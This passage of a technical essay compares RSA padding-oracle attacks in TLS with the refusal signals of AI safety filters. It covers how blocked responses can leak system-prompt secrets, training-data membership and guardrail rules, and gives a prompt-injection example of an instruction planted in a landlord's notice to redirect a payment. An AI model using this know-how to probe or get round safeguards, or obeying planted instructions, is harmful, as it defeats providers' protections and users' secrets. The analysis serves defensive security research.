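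NSS had the same fault in its arithmetic. After its developers dealt with the larger leak, a difference of about 60 nanoseconds remained, compared with just under 30 in OpenSSL. OpenSSL's smaller difference was still easier to detect because its response times varied much less. The typical variation between measurements was 0.357 microseconds for OpenSSL and 13.7 for NSS, so by the (σ/δ)² rule, NSS should need roughly 370 times as many measurements. The experiments fit this estimate, since 10,000 measurements of each kind of block were enough for OpenSSL, while even 400,000 did not give consistent results for NSS.

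Red Hat's web page *The Marvin Attack* has since added dozens of entries to its list of vulnerable software, including Apple's corecrypto, Java, Node.js, Go and the Linux kernel. Among libraries that perform RSA decryption for untrusted parties, only BearSSL and BoringSSL have been found safe. Rustls is also safe, because it never supported RSA key exchange.

The evidence that the leaks exist is stronger than the evidence that they endanger websites. Kario reports complete decryptions only against the Python libraries on a local machine. For TLS servers, Red Hat estimates that an attacker on the same network switch as the victim would need a few days against a vulnerable OpenSSL and a couple of hours against NSS. Red Hat had no reason to believe that anyone had used the attack before it was disclosed. Still, assuming that a leak is too small to measure has been a poor defense in the past.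 AlFardan and Paterson's Lucky Thirteen attack exploited a timing leak in another part of the protocol that the TLS 1.2 standard had described as probably too small to exploit.

### Repairs that hide the result

In the TLS countermeasure, the server replaces a bad premaster secret with a random one and continues. This is sound in principle but has been much harder to get right in practice. Under TLS 1.0, a server generated the random value only after a block had failed the check, so an attacker might detect the time this took. The standard also didn't clearly specify how a server should handle a wrong version number inside the secret, and in 2003 Klíma, Pokorný and Rosa used that gap to build a new oracle.

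Later versions closed these holes with longer instructions. TLS 1.2 offers two procedures, with variations for compatibility with faulty older software, and recommends one of them. Böck and colleagues could not see why it offered both. They blame the growing complexity of the countermeasures for many of the errors they found. OpenSSL did well in their scan, which suggests that the problem was in the implementation, but even OpenSSL failed when Kario measured its response times.

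Programmers often propose random delays as a cure for timing leaks. Kario (2026), in *Implementation Guidance for the PKCS #1 RSA Cryptography Specification*, lists them among the approaches that do not work, because the statistics that detect a timing difference already filter out noise. A delay chosen uniformly between 0 and 1 millisecond has a standard deviation of about 289 microseconds. Against a leak of 5 microseconds, the (σ/δ)² rule gives about 3,300, so the attacker needs thousands of measurements per question, which is feasible if he can make them in parallel. Doubling the range of delays quadruples the number of measurements he needs. According to Kario, a useful safety margin would require delays of at least a few seconds and possibly tens of seconds, which would slow the service for every honest user. Nobody has studied the best size and distribution of such delays in depth.

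Another idea is to move the TLS trick into the decryption function, so that any program calling it gets a random message instead of an error. Outside TLS this can fail if an attacker submits the same ciphertext twice, because a conforming ciphertext decrypts to the same message both times, while a nonconforming one gives a new random message each time.

The attacker can notice this without seeing the message. Suppose a program uses the message as a key to decrypt other data with AES-CBC, a common method that has its own padding check. A random key passes that check about once in 256 attempts. If the attacker sends the same ciphertext and data 1,000 times, and the program draws a fresh key each time, the chance that the check never passes is (255/256)^1000, or about 2%. A real key gives the same result all 1,000 times. So if he sees both passes and failures, he can conclude that the RSA padding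 was wrong, while a run of identical results is evidence that it was right.

TLS avoids this problem because the server contributes a new random value to every handshake. Dierks and Rescorla define the master secret, from which both sides derive their session keys, as a function of the premaster secret and random values from the client and the server. The keys therefore change with every handshake even if the premaster secret does not, so the attacker cannot tell whether the change came from the handshake's random values or from a substitute secret.

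For programs without such a source of randomness, Kario designed a form of implicit rejection in which the substitute is unpredictable but always the same for a given ciphertext. For a key whose modulus is k bytes long, the decryption function does the following:

1. It returns an error only if the ciphertext has the wrong length or is not smaller than n. Anyone can check this without the private key, so the error reveals nothing.
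2. It decrypts the ciphertext C to get the padded block.
3. It hashes the private exponent d and uses the result as the key for HMAC, a keyed hash function, which it applies to the ciphertext: K = HMAC(SHA-256(d), C).
4. From K it generates k bytes of substitute message and 128 candidate lengths. It picks the last candidate that is no greater than k − 11, the longest message the format allows.
5. It checks every padding condition, without stopping at the first failure, and remembers whether any of them failed.
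6. If all of them held, it returns the real message. Otherwise it returns the end of the substitute message, cut to the length it picked.

The function prepares the substitute message for valid ciphertexts too, and in the last step it reads both messages from memory whichever one it returns. Otherwise the extra work would reveal whether the ciphertext was valid. For a similar reason, the function can go through all 128 candidate lengths every time instead of drawing lengths until one fits. More than half of the possible candidates are short enough, so the chance that none of the 128 fits is below 2^-128.

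The attacker now learns nothing by sending the same ciphertext again, because he gets the same message back every time, whether it is real or a substitute. He cannot compute the substitute himself, since it depends on the private exponent d. He also cannot check the message by encrypting it and comparing the result with his ciphertext, because he would have to guess the padding, and even the shortest padding has about 2^64 possibilities.

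This is the best of the repairs, but it has conditions. Every program that uses the same key must follow the steps exactly. If two programs compute different substitutes, an attacker can send the same ciphertext to both and learn that it is valid if the answers match. A program that relied on errors to check whether it had the right key needs another way to check. The steps must also not leak information through their timing. When NSS adopted the method, its timing difference fell from about 5 microseconds to 60 nanoseconds, and the remaining difference came from the fault in the arithmetic. OpenSSL's developers merged the method in December 2022. Kario nonetheless calls it a last resort for software that cannot drop the old padding.

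### Removing the check

A better padding scheme, OAEP, had existed since the 1990s, but the designers of TLS kept PKCS #1 v1.5 for compatibility. In 2008, ten years after the attack, Dierks and Rescorla still required TLS 1.2 software to support a cipher suite with RSA key exchange unless an application's standard specified otherwise. OAEP would not have fully solved the problem, because Manger had attacked careless implementations of it, and the arithmetic faults in OpenSSL and NSS exposed messages under either kind of padding.

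TLS 1.3, published in 2018, dropped RSA key exchange. Client and server instead use Diffie-Hellman, in which each side contributes a fresh value and both compute the same secret from the two. The server may still sign its part with an RSA key, but it no longer uses that key to decrypt anything a client sends, so there is no padding check whose result could leak.

That protected only servers that had also switched off the old method. Jager, Schwenk and Somorovsky had already shown that an attacker could use an old, leaky server to attack TLS 1.3 connections if both used the same key. In July 2026 the Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets the standards for TLS, published RFC 10015, *Deprecating Obsolete Key Exchange Methods in TLS 1.2 and DTLS 1.2* (Aviram, 2026). It forbids clients to offer RSA key exchange in TLS 1.2 and servers to select it. Aviram's reasons include the danger of shared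 keys and the new variants of Bleichenbacher's attack that appear "every few years" because the countermeasure is so difficult to implement.

The September 2026 version of Kario's guidance forbids PKCS #1 v1.5 encryption in all online protocols, not just TLS, and allows the padding only for decrypting old data. The guidance represents the consensus of the Crypto Forum Research Group, which advises on cryptography for the internet. In early December 2026 it was with the editors of the RFC series and was still formally a draft.

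Hiding the result of the check had proved harder than removing the check. Every programmer had to find every observable difference, in every version and configuration of the software, and avoid adding new ones. Server operators could remove the check, but some old clients would no longer be able to connect. By 2018 this was a small problem on the web. The network company Cloudflare told Böck and colleagues that only about 1% of its connections still used RSA key exchange. Email was more difficult because the mail app on some old Android phones depended on it. But TLS could drop the check only because Diffie-Hellman did the same job without one, and other systems with hidden checks may have no such substitute.

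## What deployed AI filters tell the user

Companies that run AI filters usually mark a blocked request so that a customer's software can recognize it, whereas TLS programmers spent more than twenty years trying to make a failed format check look like any other failure. The companies also publish manuals explaining the marks, and these manuals are the best evidence on the first premise, that an outsider can see the outcome of a hidden check.

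### Anthropic's refusal fields

When a developer's program sends a request to one of Anthropic's models, the response includes a field called "stop_reason", which gives the reason the model stopped writing. Its value is "end_turn" after an ordinary answer, "max_tokens" after an answer that hit its length limit, and "refusal" when a safety classifier stopped the response. According to Anthropic's *Stop reasons and fallback*, a refusal is returned as a normal response with the HTTP status code for success (200), not as an error.

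A refusal usually comes with a policy category and a sentence of explanation. Anthropic lists five categories:

- "cyber", for help with malware and other cyberattacks
- "bio", for dangerous lab methods and other biological harm
- "frontier_llm", for help with developing competing AI models, which Anthropic's commercial terms restrict
- "reasoning_extraction", for requests that the model copy its internal reasoning into its answer
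- "general_harms", for other areas of the usage policy

Every category except "reasoning_extraction" carries a warning that harmless work can also trigger it.

Software is meant to act on the category, while the explanation is for people to read. Anthropic tells developers to display the explanation but not to write programs that depend on it, because the wording can change. Its sample explanation reads "This request was declined because it could enable cyber harm." AWS's *Fallback credit for refused requests (beta)*, which covers the same model on Amazon's cloud, has a sample with the same category, "cyber", but different wording in the explanation, including the phrase "restrictions on violative cyber content".

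With at most one category per refusal, there are seven possible outcomes: no refusal, a refusal in one of the five categories, or a refusal with no category. These fields can therefore carry at most log2(7) ≈ 2.8 bits about the filter's decision, compared with at most one bit from Bleichenbacher's server.

The refusal can arrive partway through an answer or before the model has written anything, in which case the text field is empty. No field shows whether the request or the answer triggered the refusal. It may not be possible to separate the two cleanly, since the classifier that Cunningham and colleagues describe evaluates them together.

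A developer can also set up a fallback in advance, either by naming up to three substitute models or by letting Anthropic choose. The response then includes the name of the model that answered. A marker in the content gives the model that declined, the model that took over and the category of the refusal. A separate log, also used for billing, lists every attempt, including those that produced no text. Anthropic's machine-readable model list doesn't include the default substitute for each model, but a developer can see Anthropic's choice in every response.

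Claude's apps show users a simpler version. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* describes a notice that the model has switched and a label naming the model that wrote the answer. The substitute is currently Opus 4.8 for offensive cybersecurity and Opus 5 for biology and AI development, so its name is a hint about the category. If the user has turned automatic switching off, the conversation pauses instead. No substitute answers requests for the model's reasoning.

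Neither developers nor app users learn which passage triggered the classifier. Anthropic's checks cover everything the model reads, including saved memory, search results and files, so the cause may be text the user did not type.

### OpenAI, Google and Microsoft

OpenAI's main programming interface, documented in *Get a model response*, can report a block as an error code, such as "bio_policy" or "image_content_policy_violation", or as an incomplete answer with the reason "content_filter". When the model itself declines, the refusal text can arrive in a separate part of the response labeled "refusal". Another error code, "misalignment_policy_violation", seems to concern what the model was doing more than what the user asked for. It can come with a public explanation and a type, such as a potentially unintended data transfer.

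For cybersecurity, the signal depends on how the customer's data is stored. Under OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*, customers with "zero data retention" may get the error "cyber_policy" for a single suspicious request, sometimes in the middle of an answer. For most other customers, the same error means that OpenAI has temporarily withdrawn access for the whole organization or one of its users after traffic exceeded some threshold. Similarly, an organization whose GPT-5 requests repeatedly reach high risk levels gets an error and a warning email. A block on an account is a much poorer oracle than a block on a request, because the customer cannot tell which requests counted towards it.

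Google has two interfaces that reveal different amounts. In the Gemini API, according to Google's *Safety settings*, a block produces an error with status 400, the code for a bad request. The error code "safety" can refer to either the request or the answer, while "jailbreak", "prohibited_content" and "blocklist" refer only to the request. The interface for cloud customers, which Google's *Safety and content filters* covers, has separate fields for requests and answers. For each category of harm, it can also return a score for how likely the content is to be harmful and another for how severe the harm would be. In Google's sample of a blocked answer, the category "dangerous content" has a probability score of 0.95422274 and a severity score of 0.43398145. The same page describes the scores as rounded to one decimal place, but these have eight.

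Microsoft, which sells access to OpenAI's models through its Azure cloud, also reports blocked requests and blocked answers differently. According to Microsoft's *Content filtering overview*, a blocked request fails with status 400 and the code "content_filter", while a blocked answer comes back as a success with "content_filter" as the reason it ended. Microsoft can also rate the severity of hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm (safe, low, medium or high) in the request and the answer, even when it blocks neither. The default threshold is medium, so a customer may see a "low" rating on a request that went through. In an example error published by Microsoft, the request contained a term on a customer's own blocklist. The error named the list and also rated the request "safe" for hate and self-harm, though neither category was involved in the block.

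| Provider | What is shown | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | That a classifier refused, usually with a category and explanation; both models' names when a fallback occurs | The score, the threshold and the passage responsible |
| OpenAI | An error code or "content_filter"; the model's own refusal as a separate part | The scores behind its policy blocks; which requests led to an account-level block |
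| Google | A reason code; for cloud customers who turn on the adjustable filters, probability and severity scores | The scores behind the fixed filters; in the Gemini API, whether "safety" refers to the request or the answer |
| Microsoft | The category, whether the request or the answer was blocked, and one of four severity levels | The exact score behind the severity level |

The graded ratings in the table come from filters that customers can adjust. Google's adjustable filters are off by default on recent models, and a customer who turns one on also chooses its threshold and therefore knows it. Google's *Understand and configure safety settings* distinguishes these filters from built-in protections that nobody can turn off, which cover severe harms such as child exploitation, cyberattacks and dangerous weapons. Google's sample of a request blocked by a built-in protection includes a reason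 code but no score.

OpenAI makes a similar division. Customers can ask for moderation scores along with an answer, and OpenAI notes that the model still generates its text normally, so the customer decides how to handle a high score. The "bio_policy" error, by contrast, has no field for a score. So for the filters that guard against the most serious misuse, an outsider mostly gets a yes or no with a label, which is close to what the 1998 server revealed.

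### When the signal is ambiguous

A person who reads "I can't help with that" may not know whether the model or a classifier declined. Software can usually distinguish the two, but Anthropic's documents are inconsistent about how. According to its page on streaming (sending text to the user as the model writes it), only classifier refusals carry the "refusal" marker. According to its billing guide for Fable 5, the model's own refusals carry it too, and developers should use the category to see which classifier acted. The guide lists only three categories, so it may be out of date. Under both accounts, a named category means that a classifier declined.

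Anthropic says that the category and explanation are both empty when a refusal fits none of the named areas, and that developers should treat this as a normal, permanent value. If the billing guide is right, an empty category could also mean that the model itself declined. A fallback would help show whether a classifier or the model refused, because only a classifier's decision triggers one. In either case, the developer knows that something blocked the response, but not why.

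Google's catch-all codes are vaguer. A request can fail with the reason "OTHER", and Google mentions in its note on that code that the interface does not support every language. An outsider who sees the code cannot be sure that a safety filter was involved.

The clearest gap in Anthropic's signals is in Managed Agents, which is still in beta. A refused turn there can end with "end_turn", the same value as a normal turn, and the details that would identify the refusal can be missing. If both happen at once, developers can't detect the refusal from either field Anthropic tells them to check.

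When an answer breaks off midway, the returned value helps identify the cause. A length limit returns "max_tokens", a classifier returns "refusal", and a dropped connection returns neither. The point where the text stops also shows roughly when the classifier acted, but the reader can't always see that point. If the developer has requested the whole answer at once and set up a fallback, Anthropic omits the text that the first model wrote before it was stopped, although the log still contains its length in tokens. The stopping point can also be misleading. Microsoft (2023) offered approved customers an asynchronous filter that released text before checking it, so the block could arrive some way after the passage that caused it.

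OpenAI's *Moderation* tells developers that a refusal can trigger a flag, presumably because a sentence declining to discuss weapons still mentions weapons. A flag on the output therefore doesn't show that the model complied with the request.

When a substitute model answers, the response may look ordinary, and the user may notice only that it is less capable. Anthropic's marker appears on the first such answer. For about an hour afterwards, requests in the same conversation that allow a fallback can go straight to the substitute, and their answers carry no marker because no model declined the requests. To detect the substitution, the developer has to check the name of the answering model and the log of attempts, which still record it.

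OpenAI was slower to tell users when it switched models. When it introduced GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, in early 2026, it sent requests that looked like risky cybersecurity work to the less capable GPT-5.2. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* describes request logs that showed which model had answered, but at that point only a test version of the command-line program displayed notices of the switch. Users of other versions could for a time receive the weaker model's answer without being notified. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI instead offers a button to retry with a faster model, and promises that this control will not switch models silently.

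### Announced and accidental signals

The SSL alert unintentionally revealed information about the contents of a decrypted block to strangers. Honest browsers had little use for it because they padded their messages correctly and rarely triggered the error. AI filters, by contrast, stop honest users regularly enough that providers expect software to depend on the refusal signals. Anthropic advises developers to count refusals separately, because a refusal arrives with the status code for success and a monitoring program that checks only for errors will miss it. It also suggests an alarm when the number of refusals diverges from the number of answers from substitute models. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) reads the same refusal fields in its software for testing models.

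If Microsoft's filtering system is down or too slow, the request goes through unfiltered, and the response contains the message "The contents are not filtered." Microsoft tells developers to check for this message. An attacker might also use it, but a company that runs a children's homework app needs to know when the filter has not run.

This changes what timing is worth to an attacker. Let Z be the outcome of the check, A the announcement in the response and T the time the response took. If the announcement is always correct, then

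P(Z | A, T) = P(Z | A)

because the outcome is already certain before anyone looks at a clock. Anthropic's streaming fallback is an example. When the first model declines before writing anything, the wait for the first piece of the response includes the time that model spent on the request. With enough measurements, someone could work out from the longer wait that a model had declined. But the first item of content in that same response is a marker with both models' names. Kario needed up to millions of connections to test for a leak in TLS, and here one response is enough without any timing at all.

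A delay also reveals little if every request shares it. Microsoft estimates that its filters add 50 to 100 milliseconds at each point where they intervene. That is the time the check takes to run, and it doesn't reveal the result if passing and failing take equally long.

Timing matters when it reveals an outcome that the response does not state. OpenAI sometimes holds back an answer while it runs additional checks. Users of Codex, its programming tool, see a notice of the delay, but API customers may see only a longer wait. If the answer then arrives as usual, the wait is the only sign that something triggered the checks. That sign is unreliable because OpenAI may temporarily check every request from an account with a lot of recent activity that its systems consider risky. OpenAI documents the delay and suggests that developers show a loading spinner, so it is evidently not hiding the practice.

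The two-stage filter that Cunningham and colleagues tested has a similar unannounced outcome. The larger classifier cleared nearly all the exchanges that the probe sent it, and the user gets a normal answer when an exchange is cleared. If the larger classifier slowed the answer measurably, an outsider could learn that the probe's score had passed its first threshold, which none of Anthropic's documented fields would reveal. A provider that wanted to hide this would face the same problem as the TLS programmers.

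Providers close accidental leaks when they consider the hidden information worth protecting. OpenAI adds random characters to the pieces of a streamed answer to make their sizes more uniform, as a defense against certain side-channel attacks. Customers can turn this off if they trust the network between their application and OpenAI. This suggests that the padding is meant to protect the user's conversation from an eavesdropper on the connection, the same threat that the browser's premaster secret faced. OpenAI openly sends its policy error codes to the customer in the same interface.

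Premise 1 therefore largely holds, by design. The main exceptions are account-level blocks, which an outsider cannot trace to a particular request, and intermediate checks after which the user still receives an ordinary answer.

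## Three things a filter's answers can reveal

The argument's second premise is that the outcome of the check depends on something worth hiding. In Bleichenbacher's 1998 attack, that was another person's message. Someone who types a request to a chatbot already knows what it says, so a block can only reveal something on the provider's side.

The outcome can be written as

D = F(q, s)

where q is the outsider's question, s is any hidden information that affects the check, F is the rule, and D is "block" or "allow". The outsider can learn about s only if some question gets different outcomes for different values of s. For the TLS server, s was the recorded message, q was the attacker's multiplier and F was the published padding format. For an AI filter, s could be a password that a developer gave the model, or the texts in the model's training data. Providers also keep parts of F private, so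 the rule itself is a third candidate.

### A password in the instructions

Developers usually begin a conversation with a system prompt, a set of instructions that the model reads but the user does not see. It describes the model's role and rules, and sometimes contains a password or an access key for another service. To keep the model from repeating such a secret, a developer can add a guard that reads each answer and blocks any that discloses it. The user can still see which answers the guard blocked.

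In *Block Means Yes*, a poster at the 2026 DEF CON hacker conference, Suto compares this arrangement directly with the attacks on encryption. The attacker chooses yes-or-no questions about the secret and the guard's decisions answer them, which makes the guard "structurally a padding oracle whose novel target is the refusal signal". The guard leaks information because its decisions are correct. The abstract is a single paragraph with no method or measurements, so it supports the logic of the comparison but gives no evidence of how often real guards leak or how many questions an attacker would need.

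The logic is sound, and others reached it earlier. Jiang, Jin and He (2024) point out in *PromptKeeper* that a standard refusal works well against harmful content but protects a secret badly. Keeping harmful text from the user is enough to prevent harm, but protecting a secret requires giving the user the same kind of reply whether or not the original answer disclosed it. TLS 1.0 required the same of servers in 1999.

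They demonstrated the problem with an email-writing assistant whose system prompt limited each draft to 100 words. Their guard returned an empty reply whenever an answer seemed to disclose part of the prompt. Users got empty replies when their guesses were close to the real limit and normal replies otherwise. The empty replies therefore revealed a range that contained the hidden number, much as an accepted block confined the premaster secret to a band. When the guard instead returned a substitute answer, written by the same model from a harmless dummy prompt, the replies stopped varying with the guess. Implicit rejection in RSA uses the same idea. The demonstration covers only one prompt and one number of little value, but the same mechanism would apply to a valuable secret.

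A guard cannot leak a secret that has no effect on its decisions. *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026) describes AdvGuard, which judges users' queries without access to the system prompt or the model's answers. Its decision is therefore D = F(q), and no number of denials reveals anything about s. But such a guard has to predict from the question alone whether the answer would disclose the secret. Jiang and colleagues tested a different query filter on a small Llama model and found that it barely helped. The similarity between the attacker's results and the hidden prompt scored 91.0 with no defense, 89.3 with the filter and 73.2 when the model had no hidden prompt to disclose. AdvGuard seems to be a better filter of this type, although its results were mixed. In one set of tests, it leaked less than PromptKeeper on the model Falcon3 and more on Qwen2.5.

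### Refusals by the model itself

A model can also leak a secret through its own refusals, without a separate guard. In *Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets*, a study called Nevan, Serpa, Rocha and Pedrini (2026) gave language models a random 16-character code to protect and a system prompt with instructions not to confirm or deny guesses about it. In an appendix, they measured how often three models refused a request containing a three-character piece of the code, compared with a similar request without one. They also tried the same piece with its capital letter in lower case. Each percentage below comes from 20 requests.

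| Model | Refusals without the piece | With the piece | With the piece in the wrong case |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiMo v2.6 Pro | 0% | 40% | 15% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 0% | 50% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The samples are small, but the main effect is unlikely to be due to chance. If the piece made no difference, there would be about a one in 600 chance that all eight of MiMo's refusals in the first two columns would fall in the second, and about a one in 4,600 chance for DeepSeek's ten. The evidence that MiMo distinguishes upper from lower case is weaker, since a gap as large as eight refusals to three would arise by chance about 8% of the time. Gemini's zeros do not rule out a weak effect, because a model that refused 10% of such requests would still have about a 12% chance of refusing none out of 20.

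Some of MiMo's replies revealed more than a refusal would, because the model left out the matching piece of text, repeated the rest and explained that the missing piece overlapped with confidential information. One of the SSL servers that Hal Finney examined in 1998 had a similar fault, because its alerts identified which check had failed. DeepSeek refused without any such explanation.

These refusals came from models, so they do not test the kind of guard that Suto describes, but they show that a refusal can depend on hidden text even when no classifier is involved. When a system has both a classifier and a model that can refuse, an outsider may not know which one refused. In *0%, 45%, or 99%*, Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026) put the same guard in front of two models and counted the refusals from each source. In the two settings that a deployed system could meet, the guard accounted for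 none of the refusals in one and 41% to 45% in the other, and the models accounted for the rest. The researchers could tell guard refusals from model refusals because they ran the guard themselves and knew its exact refusal message. They describe doing this from outside as a research problem in its own right.

A reaction to part of a code is much more dangerous than a reaction only to the whole. There are 62^16, or about 4.8 × 10^28, possible codes of 16 letters and digits, far too many to try. If a system reliably confirmed one character at a time, an attacker would need at most 62 × 16 = 992 guesses. The models in the Nevan appendix reacted to three characters at a time, and not reliably. Serpa and colleagues report the difference in refusal rates but do not report recovering the code from it, and they call the MiMo result one observed case, not a systematic study.

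An attacker may not need the refusals. In the main part of the study, 296 of 363 models disclosed the code outright at least once. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash was one of them, so it could leak the code either directly or through its refusals. The oracle is therefore mainly a concern for models and guards that are otherwise good at keeping secrets.

Developers can also avoid the problem by keeping secrets away from the model, as Serpa and colleagues recommend. *Subjects, Not Authors* (Lee and Lee, 2026) compared written instructions with software controls on the data an AI agent could obtain through its tools. Restricted fields reached the model in all 105 tests when only instructions protected them, and in none of 105 when software did. But the software protected only the fields it had been set up to recognize, and sensitive values elsewhere in the data got through in all seven tests of such values.

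### Whether a text was in the training data

Language models sometimes reproduce passages from their training data word for word. Some services therefore check the model's output against that data and block or change any passage that matches. *Privacy Side Channels in Machine Learning Systems* (Debenedetti, Severi and colleagues, 2023) shows that such a filter can reveal what the training data contains. The paper compares the problem to adding error messages to an otherwise secure encryption system.

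A perfect filter blocks every passage from the training data, so any passage the service writes was not in the data. Showing that a passage was in the data is harder, because a model might fail to write it for many reasons unrelated to the filter. An outsider needs reason to believe that the model would have written it without the filter. Some services make this easy by letting users turn the filter off. If the model writes a passage with the filter off but not with it on, the filter probably blocked it, and the passage probably matched something in the data.

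GitHub Copilot, a programming assistant, had a filter that users could turn off. Debenedetti and colleagues tested it on code added to a popular open-source project on known dates. With the filter on, Copilot could write all the code added after October 2021, but much, though not all, of the earlier code triggered the filter. The researchers concluded that Copilot's training data was probably last collected in October 2021, which matched the cutoff date of other OpenAI models. They did not know exactly how the filter worked, but it seemed to detect close matches as well as exact ones.

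A collection date is not very sensitive, so the team also tested whether a filter could leak private cryptographic keys. They built their own filter for GPT-Neo, a family of openly available language models. The filter blocked every 20-token sequence in the models' training data. They then added 1,000 private keys to the filter's list without training the models on them, so any information about the keys could only come from the filter. From the filtered output they recovered about 90% of the keys, using an average of 338,000 to 376,000 queries, depending on model size.

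This is the closest published parallel to Bleichenbacher's result. In both cases, the attacker recovered a fixed secret from a long series of answers, none of which contained it. The number of queries was also similar. Bardou and colleagues measured an average of about 216,000 for the original attack on a 1024-bit key. Both attackers also knew how the data began, because key files start with a standard line of text and padded blocks start with 00 02. But Bleichenbacher attacked a check that real servers performed on real secrets, while the keys in this experiment were in the filter only because the researchers put them there.

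Training the model with differential privacy would not have prevented the leak. This technique adds random noise during training to limit how much any single example can affect the finished model. But the filter looks up the training data directly, so a single example can still determine whether the filter blocks a passage.

*Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* (2025) found that a model can complete a passage word for word even when a search for matching word sequences finds no copy in its training data. Whether a text counts as being "in" the data depends on how much of it has to match, and how closely. A block therefore shows only that a passage matched something under the filter's definition, not that a particular document was in the collection, since the same passage may have appeared in another one. Bleichenbacher's attack had no such ambiguity,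 because only one 48-byte string was the correct premaster secret.

The result also applies to few of the filters that AI companies use. Copilot's was the only widely deployed filter the team knew of that compared output with an entire training set. A safety classifier computes a score without looking up its training examples, so no single example determines the outcome in the same way. Sharma and colleagues' classifiers also learned from examples written by a language model, so discovering that one was in the training data would not expose anyone's private information.

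A filter that stores requests can leak information about other users. Some proposed defenses keep a record of everyone's queries and reject any that closely resemble earlier ones, to catch attackers who spread their work over several accounts. Debenedetti and colleagues tested one such defense for an image classifier. They submitted 2,000 images, half of which had already been sent to the system, and could tell from the rejections, without error, which ones had been sent before. Batch-level monitoring of a language model could have the same weakness if it compared requests across accounts and visibly blocked individual ones.

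### The filter's own rule

The third thing a filter's answers can reveal is the rule that separates blocked requests from allowed ones. For safety classifiers that guard against biological or cyber misuse, this rule is the main thing an outsider could hope to learn. Yao, Xia and colleagues (2025) reported in *Black-Box Guardrail Reverse-engineering Attack* that they had approximated the guardrails of three commercial systems from the systems' responses, with a rule-matching rate above 0.92.

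A rule is a different kind of secret from a message because it has no single correct value. If an attacker gets one bit of a premaster secret wrong, the session keys he derives will be wrong too, and he will know that he has failed when the recorded traffic does not decrypt. Two different filtering rules, by contrast, can agree on almost every request that anyone sends. The success of a copy G is usually measured by how often it agrees with the original:

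P(G(x) = F(x))

This number depends heavily on which requests x the researchers choose. Cunningham and colleagues' filter flagged 0.05% of traffic, so a "copy" that never blocked anything would agree with it 99.95% of the time, even if its maker had learned nothing about the rule. If the filter blocked half of the test requests, the same copy would agree with it 50% of the time.

If an outsider also counts the model's own refusals, the copy will reflect the combined behavior of the filter and the model. The copy may be enough to predict whether a request will succeed, but it does not reveal where the classifier's threshold lies.

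A filter's rule is in one respect more exposed than an encrypted message, because even an inaccurate approximation of the rule can be useful. Someone interested in one type of request only needs to know how the filter treats that type. A developer whose harmless biology questions keep getting blocked might want this information as much as an attacker does.

The provider can change the filter's rule by moving the threshold or training a new classifier, which makes an outsider's approximation less accurate. The owner of a TLS server could change its key, but that would not make a session private again after an attacker had read it. Changing the filter's rule has limited benefit, though, because a new rule that enforces the same policy will give the same answer in clear cases. After each change, the provider must also recheck how many harmless requests the filter blocks.

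How much of the rule should be secret is also debatable. Debenedetti and colleagues assume that an attacker knows how a filter works, because they want to distinguish the protection a system's design provides from protection that comes only from obscurity, which they expect to be short-lived. A filter that stops misuse only while its rule is unknown would be at risk even if its refusals revealed nothing, since the details could leak in other ways.

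### When a refusal explains the rule

An explanation can reveal part of a rule far more directly than a series of yes-or-no answers. In *FORK*, Man, Shang and colleagues (2026) study guards that check each of an AI agent's actions before the agent carries it out. They warn, citing Serge Vaudenay's 2002 work on padding oracles, that an explanation also gives an attacker feedback for the next attempt.

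In their example, a user asks an agent to read a landlord's notice and adjust a rent payment, but an attacker has planted an instruction in the notice to send the money to a different account. The guard blocks the payment and must return a message to the agent. If the message says only that the request cannot be completed, the agent stops without adjusting the rent. If it explains that a new recipient must appear in at least two transaction records, the attacker learns what to forge. A safer message says that the user's request covers the amount but not the recipient. This lets the agent correct the payment without showing the attacker a condition to fake.

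Man and colleagues also measured the effect of such messages. Attacks succeeded 30.3% of the time against a guard that gave no reasons, 39.3% when the guard followed hand-written rules for explaining its decisions, and 31.1% when it gave explanations that the system had refined by practicing against an attacker. The wording of an explanation therefore mattered more than whether the guard gave one. But most of the successes did not depend on a revealing explanation, since nearly a third of the attacks succeeded even against the silent guard.

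The public messages from AI companies' safety classifiers are closer to the safer kind. Anthropic's sample explanation, for instance, names one of the company's published policy areas but no condition a user could meet to get the request through.

### Which secrets resemble the message of 1998

The three candidates differ from the premaster secret in ways that affect how serious a leak would be.

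| Secret | Is there one correct value? | Is a near miss useful? | Can the owner replace it after a leak? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Premaster secret | Yes | Only if few possibilities remain | No, the recorded session stays readable |
| Password in the instructions | Yes | Only if few possibilities remain | Yes |
| Text in the training data | For an exact copy, yes; otherwise it depends on what counts as a match | Often, since part of a private document can be damaging | No, retraining cannot make the text private again |
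| The filter's rule | No | Yes | Yes, though clear cases will stay the same |

The precedent is closest for a password in the system prompt. The password is fixed and unknown to the outsider, and the decisions of a guard that reads the model's answers depend on it. The comparison is also close for training data when a filter looks for exact matches, and the experiment with private keys shows that the filter's answers can be enough to recover a whole secret. The comparison is loose for the filter's rule, which an outsider can only approximate.

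Most of the filters described in the previous section fall into the loose category. A classifier for dangerous biology is unlikely to react to a password, even if its input contains one, and it does not compare answers with the model's training data. Premise 2 is therefore strong for guards that protect a particular piece of information but much weaker for safety classifiers, because the main secret at stake there is a rule that the provider has already partly published and can revise.

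## Where the comparison fails: format, structure and noise

The argument's third premise is that information from the answers to related questions accumulates. In Bleichenbacher's attack it accumulates arithmetically, because each acceptance narrows the range that contains one fixed number. A safety classifier uses a model to classify text by its meaning, and nothing guarantees that its decisions will combine in the same way.

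### A rule about bytes and a judgement about harm

A padding check is a fixed test on bytes. A correct program needs only one pass over the block and cannot misclassify it, because the four conditions fully define "conforming". Not every program applied the full definition. Bardou and colleagues found that cryptographic devices implemented the check differently, and their attack on the most vulnerable devices needed a median of only 3,800 queries. An attacker can work with any version of the check, as long as the device applies it the same way every time.

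Unlike valid padding, harm has no precise definition. In *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*, Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026) work out what a perfect guard against harmful text would need, treating a policy as a set of forbidden texts. A guard is sound if it blocks every forbidden text, permissive if it passes every permitted one, and exact if it does both. A guard can easily be sound by blocking everything or permissive by passing everything.

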